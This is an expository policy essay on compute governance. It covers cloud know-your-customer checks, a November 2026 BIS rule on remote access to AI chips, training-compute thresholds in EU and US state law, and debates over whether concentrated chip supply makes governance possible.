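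Cloud providers that rent out chips are well placed to see who is using them. Several governments and researchers have therefore proposed that these providers carry out know-your-customer (KYC) checks, as banks do. Separate laws impose duties on the developers of very large models, and some of these laws require developers to tell a government that such a model exists.

### What a cloud provider can see

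A cloud provider knows a good deal about its customers because it has to bill them. It has each customer's name, means of payment and the IP addresses the customer logs in from. It also knows which chips the customer reserved, how many, for how long, and whether fast network links connect them. Large orders usually take months to negotiate, so the provider's sales staff may know the customer's plans fairly well.

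Without inspecting the work, the provider can only put an upper limit on how much computation the customer did. If a customer rents 32,500 H100s for 90 days, the chips can perform at most about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations with 16-bit numbers. The bill would be the same whether the customer used them to train one enormous model, to train fifty small ones, or to answer questions from the users of a finished chatbot.

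Power use and network traffic can help a provider infer what a customer is running. A big training run keeps thousands of chips busy at a steady rate and moves a lot of data between them, while the load from a chatbot rises and falls with the time of day. These signs aren't conclusive, because a customer can run both kinds of work on the same chips. The provider would have to look at the customer's code or data to be certain, and customers with trade secrets expect it not to.

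The provider also deals only with its own customer, who may be renting on behalf of someone else. A shell company with a clean record and a bank account in Singapore can pass an identity check that its real owner would fail.

Customer checks don't help when a developer owns its data centre, because there is no customer to check. Google trains its models on chips it designed, in buildings it controls, so no outside cloud company handles the order. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute, so a duty on cloud providers would cover most of their work but not Google's. A government that wants to know about all large training runs has to put the duty on developers or on the owners of large clusters as well.

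### Early proposals and the 2023 order

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, set out a detailed scheme for customer checks. They argued that control over rented compute could be more precise than control over chip sales. An exporter can't recall a chip it has shipped, but a cloud provider can limit how much a customer uses and suspend access at any time. They wanted the checks to apply only above a threshold of compute, which the government would adjust, so that providers would not have to investigate every small business that rented a few chips.

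US policy on cloud customers began with concern about hackers who rented American servers to carry out attacks. In January 2021, at the end of his first term, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for foreign customers of American cloud companies.

Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the federal government about any plan to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³. Developers also had to report how they protected the model's weights and what their safety tests had found. The order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president demand information from industry.

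The order also covered developers that owned their data centres, by requiring anyone who acquired or possessed a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second to report its location and total computing power. The order did not specify a number format, so the threshold is equivalent to roughly 50,500 H100s at their peak 8-bit speed, or twice as many at 16 bits.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that combined the 2021 identity checks with a reporting duty from Biden's order. According to a National Law Review summary, cloud providers would have had to collect each foreign customer's name, address, source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses. They would also have had to identify the customer's beneficial owners, meaning individuals who exercised substantial control over it or owned at least 25 per cent. If five investors each owned 20 per cent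 of a company, none would have met the ownership threshold, so the provider would have had to establish who controlled it.

The proposal also covered foreign resellers of American cloud services. Providers and resellers would have had to report known cases of foreign persons training large models that could help with malicious cyber activity, according to another summary from the National Law Review. Because the requirement covered only known cases, a provider that never examined its customers' work would have had little to report unless a customer told it what the chips were for.

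Commerce did not finalise the rule before Biden left office. Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025. This ended the federal duty to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and removed the basis for the proposed reports on foreign customers. The 2021 order on identity checks remained in place.

### The remote access rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) returned to the problem in November 2026 through export controls. It announced a new rule in a press release dated 15 November, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule took effect on publication four days later, although BIS is taking comments on it into January 2027.

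Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips or servers to a data centre outside the United States if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP (the sum of the total processing performance of all the chips concerned). These are companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm alert, lists 24 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

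BIS reviews applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban, but the threshold is low. By the National Law Review article's calculation, five racks of Nvidia's GB200 system, with 72 chips each, are enough to exceed it. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a customer could have received 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the threshold.

A data centre operator can't stay below the threshold by spreading a customer's work over several buildings, because BIS counts linked data centres together, even if the link is only digital. Morrison Foerster explains that this covers sites connected to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single whole.

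It is less clear how to count several Chinese customers at one site. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the total as the access that "companies" within the rule's scope receive, which suggests adding their access together. Katten refers to access for "a" company and advises operators to track compute by customer group. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rented 400 H100s, their combined total would be over the threshold, though each company's own total would be well under it. Operators will probably want BIS to settle this before they sign many contracts.

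#### Two layers of checks

BIS relies on chip sellers to make data centres check their customers. A seller must obtain information about the data centre's KYC checks and be able to give it to BIS. The information must cover whether anyone in China or another restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

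This is much stricter than asking the seller to report what it already knows. A data centre that does not investigate its customers will struggle to buy chips, so even a foreign operator with no office in the United States has a strong reason to check who its customers are.

Responsibility also passes to data centre operators after the sale. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), a supplier that ships without a licence must warn the recipient in writing that the recipient would need authorization to start providing restricted access above the threshold. If the data centre later takes on a large Chinese customer, BIS treats the change as a new transfer of the chips, even if the current operator had no part in importing them. American-owned data centres abroad are subject to the same requirement.

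BIS also tried to cover customers who rent chips on behalf of others. A licence may be necessary when a company outside the restricted countries rents the chips and uses them to train models for a Chinese company, or to provide models to one. A data centre can check a customer's registration papers fairly easily, but it has to ask the customer whom the model will serve. Katten recommends contracts that prohibit use or resale for restricted companies and let the operator audit and suspend the customer. A dishonest customer could sign such a contract anyway, and BIS faces the same difficulty with resellers and intermediaries like Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that US officials have investigated over suspected diversion of Nvidia chips to China.

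The exception for recommender systems also depends on what the customer tells the operator. An operator needs no licence if a Chinese company uses the chips only to rank or suggest products and content, provided the arrangement is reported to BIS. The exception does not cover any system that generates text, images, software or other new content. The same chips can do both jobs, so the operator has to know what is running on them. Katten adds that the rule's introduction appears to conflict with its text, because the introduction allows services for recommender systems to continue for only 90 days without a licence.

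#### Existing services and the five countries

A data centre that was already providing restricted access above the threshold has 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS says operators who miss the deadline face future export restrictions. That is a serious threat even without a fine, because data centres need a steady supply of replacement parts and newer chips.

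The separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies whatever the recipient plans to do with the chips, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. In that case the exporter files monthly reports instead. These include the parties and their parents, the final destination, the product, its TPP and the quantity (National Law Review, 2026). Holland & Knight also reports a new licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, but BIS's summary of the rule mentions only the five countries.

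The exception gives American cloud companies an advantage in Southeast Asia. Microsoft can install chips in Malaysia after some paperwork, while a Malaysian competitor has to wait for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to review its supplier's application. Over time this could give the few companies that already own most of the world's AI compute a larger share of the region's chips. BIS would then have fewer and better-known operators to watch, although local governments may resent the arrangement. In the text of the rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS also warns countries that tolerate evasion that they could face import restrictions or lose standing in the export control system.

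When BIS formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, it also dropped the control on the weights of advanced models. A Chinese company that can't rent the chips to train a model may therefore still be able to obtain one that someone else has trained, unless training or supplying the model brings the data centre under the new rule.

The rule covers exports and transfers within foreign countries, so it doesn't reach compute rented from a facility inside the United States, as the National Law Review article on the toaster points out. Because of this large omission, a Chinese company could rent 5,000 H100s in Virginia without triggering the licence requirement. The 2024 proposal would at least have made the American provider identify the company and its owners.

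### The dispute over legal authority

For many years BIS told companies that renting out computing power was not an export. It took this position in an advisory opinion in January 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. BIS reasoned that the provider sends the customer the results of a calculation, but no hardware, software or technology.

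The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would expand BIS's authority to cover foreign persons' use of controlled items over the internet (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*). The bill has not become law. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported it, apparently because the agency thought it needed a new statute to do what it has now done by rule.

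That is awkward for BIS but not decisive. Agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm a power they believe they already have, because a clear statute is easier to defend. BIS also wrote most of the rule as a control on hardware, requiring a licence to send chips to a data centre with a particular use. Export law has long restricted goods based on their end use. For example, an ordinary pump may need a licence if the exporter knows it is going to a chemical weapons plant.

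The argument works well for new shipments. It also works reasonably well when a data centre took on a Chinese customer after the rule took effect, because export law already treats a change in an item's use within a foreign country as a transfer.

BIS has a weaker legal basis for requiring licences from data centres that continue to serve the same customers. These data centres need a licence within 90 days even though they have not shipped or changed anything. WilmerHale observes that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition such a licence would lift. If BIS is licensing the service itself, it is claiming the power it had previously said it lacked.

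The dispute also extends to past conduct, because BIS now says that its October 2023 control on chips exported "for" a Chinese company always covered some rentals. On this reading, exporters already needed a licence if a Chinese company was the exclusive or primary remote user of the data centre, with more than 50 per cent of its compute. BIS encourages companies that broke this requirement to report themselves.

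The older control and the new one can give opposite results. If a data centre with 1,000 H100s rents 600 to a Chinese company, that company is the main user, so on BIS's reading the exporter has needed a licence since 2023, even though 600 H100s fall below the new threshold. If a centre with 10,000 chips rents 3,000 to the same company, the older control doesn't apply but the new one does.

Wiley's alert concludes that US controls did not bar this kind of remote access before November 2026, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments contestable. The companies have a fair complaint, since BIS had published advice that suggested otherwise and never clearly withdrew it for AI chips. A court may not decide the matter soon, because Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 export control statute from the usual law on judicial review of agencies. A company might therefore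 have to raise the issue while defending itself against a penalty.

BIS's announcement says the rule was written by and at the direction of the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale reads this unusual wording as a sign that government agencies also disagreed over whether to issue the rule. If the agencies responsible for the rule are reluctant to support it, it may be easier to weaken during the comment period.

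### Training thresholds in European and state law

The laws on large training runs impose duties on the developer, so they apply whether it rents or owns its chips.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of learning that the model will reach it. Developers allocate compute well in advance, so they will often know before training ends. They can try to rebut the presumption by showing that the model lacks the dangerous capabilities the law covers. Unless they succeed, they must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

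California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold ten times higher, 10²⁶ FLOP. California counts compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. In both states, the heaviest duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million.

| Law | Threshold | What developers must report or publish | To whom | In force from |
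|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | That a model has reached or will reach the threshold; serious incidents | European Commission, through its AI Office | 2 August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP; $500 million in revenue for the heaviest duties | Safety framework and model reports; serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days | The public; incidents to the Office of Emergency Services | 1 January 2026 |
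| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP; $500 million in revenue for the heaviest duties | Safety framework; safety incidents within 72 hours | The public; incidents to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |

Large developers in California must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. In the EU, developers' duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine them began in August 2026.

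Illinois has followed the two larger states in adding a revenue test to its law, SB 315. The test is meant to spare universities and small companies with access to a great deal of compute from needing a technology giant's compliance department. But revenue is a poor measure of what a developer can build. A start-up with $5 billion from investors and no revenue could train a model as large as Google's. In California it would still have to report serious incidents and publish some information about the model, but it would not have to write and follow a safety framework.

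The EU has no revenue test for this presumption, and its reporting duty is closer than the states' to the one Trump revoked. A developer must tell the Commission about a model because of its size, even if nothing has gone wrong. California and New York mostly collect information about safety practices and incidents. Neither requires a developer to report the start of a large run, so California officials may first learn of a model when its developer publishes a report on it.

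### Converting the thresholds into chips

BIS's threshold measures how much computing capacity a customer can use at any moment, while the training thresholds measure the total number of operations over a whole run. Comparing them requires assuming how long the run lasts and how efficiently it uses the chips.

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so BIS's threshold comes to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips.

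For the training run, assume 90 days, 16-bit numbers and 40 per cent of peak speed. Dividing the TPP by 16 gives the H100's peak 16-bit speed, 989.5 trillion operations per second. Over 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, one chip would perform

989.5 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.08 × 10²¹ operations.

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore need about 32,500 H100s, 43 times BIS's threshold. Using 8-bit numbers would make the chips up to twice as fast, so the run could need as few as about 16,250. A longer run would also need fewer chips. Using newer chips with a higher TPP would make little difference to the ratio, because it would reduce both counts by about the same factor.

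| Threshold | H100s | Cost of the chips at $25,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| BIS remote access rule, 12,000,000 TPP | 758 | $19 million |
| EU, 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days | 3,250 | $81 million |
| California and New York, 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days | 32,500 | $810 million |

A customer that rented 758 H100s and ran them at 40 per cent of peak speed would take nearly 13 months to reach the EU's threshold and more than ten and a half years to reach California's.

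The difference reflects whom each rule is meant to affect. Lawmakers in California and New York wanted to supervise a few frontier developers and leave everyone else alone, so they chose a threshold that very few training runs reach. BIS distrusts the customer and wants to review a Chinese company's access long before that company could train a leading model. It also counts chips used to run models as well as those used to train them.

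Still, 758 chips is a low threshold for BIS's stated purpose of stopping companies in countries of concern from using American chips to train advanced models, because a training run that takes a decade on that many chips is impractical. A low threshold does leave a margin for customers who split their orders among several providers and for future training methods that need less compute. It also gives BIS information about a lot of ordinary business. Whether the low threshold is worth the trouble depends on how quickly BIS handles applications and whether it approves the harmless ones.

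### What a fragmented cloud market would change

Customer checks are fairly cheap while five companies own most of the world's AI compute. Each company can spread the cost of a compliance department over an enormous number of chips, and BIS can get to know the people who run it.

If many smaller companies owned the chips, BIS's rule would become considerably more expensive. An operator with only about $19 million worth of H100s could exceed the threshold, so hundreds of companies might have to trace their customers' owners. Part of the cost of doing this is the same whether a data centre has 1,000 chips or 100,000. Katten already advises lenders to check for export control problems before they finance data centres, and these checks would add to costs, particularly for new entrants.

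Evasion would also become easier. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of 20 unrelated providers, 14,000 in total, with no single provider over the threshold. BIS's provision on linked data centres wouldn't clearly help, since the providers would have no common network and might not know about one another. Training one large model across 20 sites would be hard, because the chips would sit idle much of the time while data arrived from other sites. The company could run finished models or many smaller experiments without that difficulty.

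BIS has some protection against this while few companies sell chips. Nvidia can refuse to supply a small data centre in Thailand that won't explain who its customers are, and the data centre has few other suppliers to turn to. Concentrated chip sales therefore partly make up for a more dispersed cloud market. If there were more chip sellers too, a data centre that failed one company's checks could try another, and BIS would have to compare all the sellers' records to notice.

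Reporting by developers would cost about the same in a fragmented market. The number of companies that can carry out a 10²⁶ FLOP run depends mainly on money and talent, and each would file the same reports however many providers it used. But the government would lose a good way to check those reports. A single provider that rents out 32,500 connected chips for three months has reason to suspect a very large training run. If the developer divided the work evenly among five providers, each would see only 6,500 chips in use and could reasonably assume the job was smaller.

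## The case that concentrated supply makes governance possible

A few large cloud providers are easier to supervise than hundreds of small ones. Several researchers argue similarly that governments can withhold AI chips, count them and find out who uses them largely because so few companies make and own them. One of these researchers wants governments to keep the number of companies small.

### What concentration adds to a physical good

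*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) is the standard statement of this view. It gives four reasons why compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or talent: compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is extremely concentrated. The paper calls concentration "a key factor enhancing" the other three properties. It doesn't explain how concentration helps each one, but the reasoning is fairly easy to infer.

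A large training run is detectable because it needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. Sastry and colleagues cite an Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100s, which would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling. A determined owner could still hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, but when only a few companies sell the chips, officials can also look for it through sales records. A sale of 20,000 chips to a company with no known data centre would be worth investigating. Officials would also have relatively few records to check, since high-end AI chips made up less than 1 per cent of all advanced chips produced in 2022.

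Chips are excludable because whoever holds one can disconnect other users, and two people can't use the same computing power at once. The RSA encryption algorithm lacked these properties, and the US government tried and failed to restrict it in the 1970s. But a seller's refusal matters little if the buyer can go to a competitor, so refusal is more effective when supply is concentrated. New sellers are also slow to appear, since technology such as extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

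Concentration probably adds least to quantifiability. A chip performs the same number of operations per second however many companies make chips. Having few makers does make total supply easier to estimate, because orders at a handful of companies cover most of the world's chips. In their summary of *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues claim only that concentration enhances detectability and excludability.

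Concentrated supply alone isn't enough to make governance possible. Sastry and colleagues also rate trained AI models as highly concentrated, since few developers can build the best ones, but low on detectability and quantifiability. A model is a file, and once it leaks, the small number of developers is little help in finding the copies.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Sastry and colleagues compare chips with uranium, another physical input that is hard to produce and has both safe and dangerous uses. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member governments coordinate nuclear export controls, has a list of controlled goods that also have civilian uses. According to a summary of their paper by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, each of these goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies.

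The number of manufacturers matters because a buyer needs only one of them to agree to a sale. If each manufacturer independently had a 95 per cent chance of recognising and refusing a disguised buyer, the chance that all of them would refuse would be 86 per cent with three manufacturers, 74 per cent with six and only 5 per cent with 59. Having fewer manufacturers still reduces the chances for a mistake when their decisions aren't independent, as in reality, where a good disguise may fool all of them and a warning from one may alert the rest.

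This is somewhat unfair to the nuclear side, because it compares the most concentrated steps in the chip supply chain with every item on the nuclear list. Many more than three companies sell AI servers or rent out chips. A smuggler who wants finished chips can try to deceive one of those companies without dealing with TSMC.

The analogy between chips and uranium works best for production. Making advanced chips and enriching uranium both require large investments in specialised plants, and officials can measure the output of both. Sastry and colleagues note that a chip is more like a centrifuge than uranium, because it does the processing. That arguably strengthens the case for controlling chips. Nuclear inspectors pay close attention to enrichment capacity because it largely determines how quickly a state could make bomb material.

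The analogy with uranium is weaker after the sale. Uranium's radioactivity helps border officials detect it, while AI chips give off no such signal. Chips are also sold in enormous volumes, and most presumably go to customers with ordinary commercial reasons for wanting them. A state that obtains a nuclear weapon design still has to produce the material, whereas someone who obtains a trained model's weights can run the model with far fewer chips than it took to train.

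The nuclear record also suggests that governments can limit the spread of a technology without an extremely concentrated supply. Sastry and colleagues give export controls and inspections some of the credit for the slow spread of nuclear weapons, although North Korea built up its nuclear capacity partly through illegal networks. Governments achieved this by coordinating their rules, even though some goods had dozens of manufacturers. If chip production spread to more countries, similar coordination could make up for some of the lost concentration, provided the new producers' governments were willing to take part.

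### Barnett's argument for keeping the supply narrow

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) goes further and recommends preserving concentration. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, asks whether governments could still halt or slow frontier AI development if they came to think it too dangerous. He considers an international ban on training above a compute threshold. To enforce it, governments would gather all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips as they are made, and let rival states verify that they had done so.

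Barnett calls the concentration of the chip supply chain "a governance asset that should be actively preserved". New chips come from few sources, so officials can count them before they disperse, and inspectors would have fewer plants to monitor. Barnett thinks tracking new chips is considerably easier than finding chips that companies have already sold, so he wants governments to protect the stage at which tracking works best.

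This means using export controls on chipmaking machines to keep advanced manufacturing from spreading to more countries. At a minimum, Barnett would allow exports of the machines only to places likely to accept inspection under a future agreement. He doubts that anyone will soon find a way to make AI chips without enormous factories, since new chipmaking processes have taken decades to mature.

He also wants governments to limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and to promote cloud access instead. A university that needs 200 chips would rent them from a large provider, and the chips would stay in a data centre that officials already know about. The university could do the same research, but it would depend on the provider's prices and terms. The few companies that already own most of the world's AI compute would probably end up with more. Officials could know where a chip is without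 knowing who is using it, so this policy would still need good customer checks.

Barnett acknowledges that being able to track a high share of chips may not be enough, because the remainder could still be enough for a large training run. The five designers compared earlier shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. If officials lost track of 1 per cent of them, the missing 45,000 or so would be more than enough, by the earlier calculation, for a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 90 days. Bringing the missing chips together would be difficult, but a ban would still leave little room for error. Barnett therefore also recommends that new chips work only if they securely confirm their location.

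This case is more persuasive to those who think governments are likely to want to restrain AI at some point. Barnett argues that the spread of chipmaking is hard to reverse, so it makes sense to keep that option open while doing so is fairly cheap. He says the same infrastructure would also help a government that only wanted to slow development or require certain safety techniques. But he concedes that it matters less for a system based mainly on legal liability or on companies' reports about their own safety work.

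### Cutting buyers off and watching them

Barnett assumes that governments can use a narrow supply chain for their own purposes. The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) explain in *Weaponised interdependence* how governments did this with finance and the internet. Both networks grew around a few hubs because new users gain most by connecting where others already are. The companies at these hubs wanted efficiency and profit, but their position also gave governments with authority over them a way to pressure people far beyond their borders.

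Farrell and Newman describe two forms of this power. The chokepoint effect is a government's ability to deny others the use of a hub. The panopticon effect is its ability to gather information that passes through the hub, and is named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which one observer could watch everyone. Britain had a similar ability before the First World War. As the centre of world trade, finance and insurance, it could see where strategic goods were going and how it might interrupt them.

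A government also needs the right domestic institutions. In international bank messaging, the United States and its allies could demand data from the hub and cut countries off from it. On the internet, the United States could require American companies to hand over information, but it lacked comparable institutions for ordering them to exclude another country.

Export licensing gives the US government a well-developed way to cut off buyers of AI chips. Its access to information is patchier. American companies have much of the relevant information, but the government gave up one of its main means of collecting it when Trump revoked the federal duty to report large training runs.

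Farrell and Newman exclude commodities that have many suppliers and need no network infrastructure from their theory, so it applies to AI chips only while the market stays concentrated. They argue that the hubs of lopsided networks tend to reinforce themselves over the short to medium term, though they allow that networks may change eventually. An older view, associated with Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, holds that such networks even out as new hubs emerge.

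### What losing a supplier costs

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) quantifies this kind of leverage. In its model, a dominant country threatens to withhold inputs unless a foreign company does what it asks. The most the country can demand is the difference between the company's profit if it complies and its profit if it refuses and has to manage without the inputs.

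To estimate the cost of managing without, they use a standard formula from trade economics. Let s be the share of the buyer's spending on an input that goes to the suppliers it would lose, and let σ, which is greater than 1, measure how easily the buyer can substitute one supplier's product for another's. The buyer's cost of getting the same benefit from the remaining suppliers rises by the factor

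(1 − s)^(−1/(σ − 1)).

The formula comes from how economists calculate the cost of a basket of similar but imperfectly interchangeable products. They add one term per supplier, each proportional to that supplier's share of the buyer's spending, and raise the sum to the power 1/(1 − σ). If suppliers with a combined share s disappear, a fraction 1 − s of the sum remains. Raising that fraction to the same power gives the factor by which the cost rises.

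| Share lost | Cost factor at σ = 2 | Cost factor at σ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.2 |
| 80% | 5 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 10 | 1.8 |
| 95% | 20 | 2.1 |

At σ = 2, a dominant supplier whose share falls from 95 to 90 per cent loses half of this effect, while a fall from 55 to 50 per cent reduces the factor from 2.2 to 2. A small competitor can therefore help a threatened buyer considerably when the dominant supplier is close to a monopoly. Clayton and colleagues make the same point about finance. They estimate that the United States and its allies often supply more than 80 or 90 per cent of a country's foreign financial services, and argue that an alternative provider with a 10 per cent share would let a small or medium-sized economy withstand much of the pressure without becoming vulnerable to the new provider.

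Most of the governance value of concentrated supply lies in the last few percentage points of market share, so a government could lose much of its leverage while its companies still dominated sales.

How easily a buyer can replace lost suppliers matters at least as much as their market share. At an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 5, losing suppliers with 95 per cent of the market only about doubles the buyer's costs. Clayton and colleagues use a σ of 1.78 for foreign financial services and 6 for other foreign goods and services. At those values, losing suppliers with 90 per cent of the market would raise costs about 19-fold for financial services but only 1.6-fold for other goods and services. Clayton and colleagues give no estimate for AI chips. Code written for CUDA makes Nvidia's chips harder to replace, while tools that let the same code run on several kinds of chip make them easier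 to replace.

The formula also helps explain why the United States needs its allies. Micron, the only American maker of high-bandwidth memory, has a little over a fifth of the market. If only Micron stopped selling to a typical buyer, the cost factor at σ = 2 would be about 1.3. If Samsung also stopped but SK Hynix, with 57 per cent of the market, did not, the factor would be about 1.8. If all three stopped, the buyer would have no supplier left and the formula would give an infinite cost.

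If a supplier seems impossible to replace, the market may be defined too narrowly. ASML has no competitor in extreme-ultraviolet lithography, but SMIC still makes AI processors with older machines, at a lower yield.

The formula also assumes that the remaining suppliers can meet extra demand at unchanged prices. Chip factories can't do this quickly, so the immediate harm to a buyer could be much greater than the table suggests. Clayton and colleagues apply the formula only to foreign inputs, and their full measure also accounts for domestic substitutes and how much the buyer spends on the input. They treat the target country as too small to affect world prices, which is a poor description of China.

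*Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) assumes that both sides lose when a sanction ends a trading relationship. A ban on chip sales costs Nvidia revenue, and a ban on sales of chipmaking machines costs ASML revenue, so a threat to impose either ban is credible only if the company's government is willing to accept that loss.

### Which layer has to be concentrated

In their paper, Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the data-centre GPU market at over 90 per cent. Google's chips have since become a serious alternative to Nvidia's, but that alone does little to weaken a government's ability to withhold chips.

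Suppose ten companies designed equally good AI chips and each had a tenth of the market, but all of them used TSMC's factories, ASML's machines and memory from the same three firms. A buyer refused by one designer could approach the other nine, but governments with authority over TSMC could still stop all ten from supplying that buyer. The governments would need to control only one step that the buyer couldn't replace, such as the factory or the memory.

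Competition between chip designers would have more effect on what the government can find out. ASML knows which factories have its machines, and TSMC knows whose designs it is making, but neither necessarily knows which data centre will receive the finished chips. Designers and server manufacturers are closer to the final customer. With ten designers, officials would have to combine ten sets of sales records to see that one buyer had placed small orders with all of them.

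Even if no single chip designer dominated the market, officials could check each designer's reported output against the high-bandwidth memory it received. An H100 uses 80 gigabytes, for example, so 8 million gigabytes is enough for at most 100,000 chips. If a designer had received that much memory and reported making only 60,000 chips, officials could ask where the rest of the memory had gone. The check becomes less precise when designers use different amounts of memory per chip.

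| Layer | What a government can do when there are few suppliers | What more competition would change |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Limit who can build advanced factories | A supplier outside allied control could equip new factories |
| Fabrication, packaging and memory | Count chips or components at source and refuse production for banned buyers | Allied competitors would add plants to inspect; others could supply banned buyers |
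| Chip design | Trace buyers through a few sets of sales records | More records to combine, with the same factories still needed |
| Cloud | Check large customers through a few providers | More providers to supervise and more ways to split orders |

Even upstream, one supplier isn't always much better than three. If Intel and Samsung took a large part of TSMC's business, inspectors would have more plants to visit, but still a manageable number. American, South Korean and Taiwanese officials would have to cooperate, as they already do to some extent. A Chinese foundry with the same market share would be a much bigger problem for export controls, because those governments could not make it refuse Chinese customers. Barnett's proposal might still work if China joined the agreement and admitted inspectors.

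The cloud layer, which Akimitsu finds much less concentrated than earlier steps in the supply chain, matters most for customer checks. Control of ASML and TSMC helps a government decide where new chips go, but it doesn't show which of a data centre's customers is training a large model.

### Who holds the leverage

These arguments show how concentrated supply could help a government, but they leave open what the government would do with its power. In Clayton and colleagues' model, a dominant country can demand money, restrictions on trade or political concessions. It could use the same power to demand safety tests, but it might prefer money. The 25 per cent fee in Trump's plan for H200 sales to China is a payment of this kind.

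The government with authority over a hub may also act against the wishes of countries that helped build it. When the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, many of the penalties applied to foreign companies, including some that might have had no presence in the United States. Farrell and Newman report that European allies protested, and that France's finance minister objected that the United States was not the world's "economic policeman". The Dutch government is in a similar position to those allies over ASML and the Match Act.

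A dominant country can also put pressure directly on foreign companies. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) point out in *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* that a company gives less weight than its government would to the wider consequences of giving in. The November 2026 remote access rule could work this way. A data centre in Malaysia that needs American chips has a strong reason to turn away Chinese customers, whether or not the Malaysian government wants it to.

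China also has leverage, because it dominates rare earth and graphite processing and gallium production. American officials are unlikely to see this as an asset for governance, though it would be one if concentration helped governance no matter who controlled the supply. Chinese officials have as little reason to welcome American control over chips.

Supporters of compute governance recognise the danger. Heim and colleagues call it "a double-edged sword" that governments could use to infringe civil liberties or entrench authoritarian rule. Sastry and colleagues recommend limiting controls to industrial-scale AI computing and reviewing them at least once a year. They also suggest safeguards such as public consultation on new rules and judicial review. American chip controls fall short on both, because BIS put its remote access rule into effect before taking comments and the usual law on judicial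 review mostly doesn't apply.

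## The case that using the leverage wears it away

A buyer that loses its supplier, or expects to, has a strong reason to find or build another. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues on these grounds that refusing to sell AI chips to China uses up the advantage that made refusal possible. He would sell widely, give American customers the best chips first, and count on everyone else to remain dependent.

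### Selling to keep buyers dependent

Huang made this argument to members of Congress on 1 December 2026, in a statement published in The Business Times' *‘I take full responsibility’*. He said the US government is better able to decide who gets the most advanced technology when American technology sets the global standard for AI infrastructure. In another part of the statement, which appears in Business Today's *US chip restrictions could strengthen Huawei*, he said restricting American suppliers can instead give Huawei "a protected home market".

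A protected market helps Huawei because a young chip company needs paying customers to finance its next design, and it learns from their complaints. It also needs developers who write software for its chips. Chinese companies that would have bought from Nvidia provide all of this when they have to buy from Huawei instead. The Dossier's *Jensen Huang is a patriot, and he has a genuine strategy*, an article in a partisan newsletter that supports Huang, calls selling older Nvidia chips to China "revenue denial" because each order Nvidia wins takes money from a Chinese competitor. The article concedes that Beijing would keep subsidising its chipmakers, but argues that making them rely on subsidies is different from handing them customers.

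Software makes the dependence last. In an April 2026 podcast interview quoted in Recently Heard's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang ‘nearly Lost His Composure’* (2026), Huang said of computing platforms that "these ecosystems are hard to replace". Apple and Tesla are a counterexample, since both sold freely in China and Chinese companies still learned to compete with them. Huang replied that people can switch car brands far more easily than developers can switch computing platforms. If he is right, denial is also hard to undo, because developers who have moved to Huawei's software will be just as reluctant to move back.

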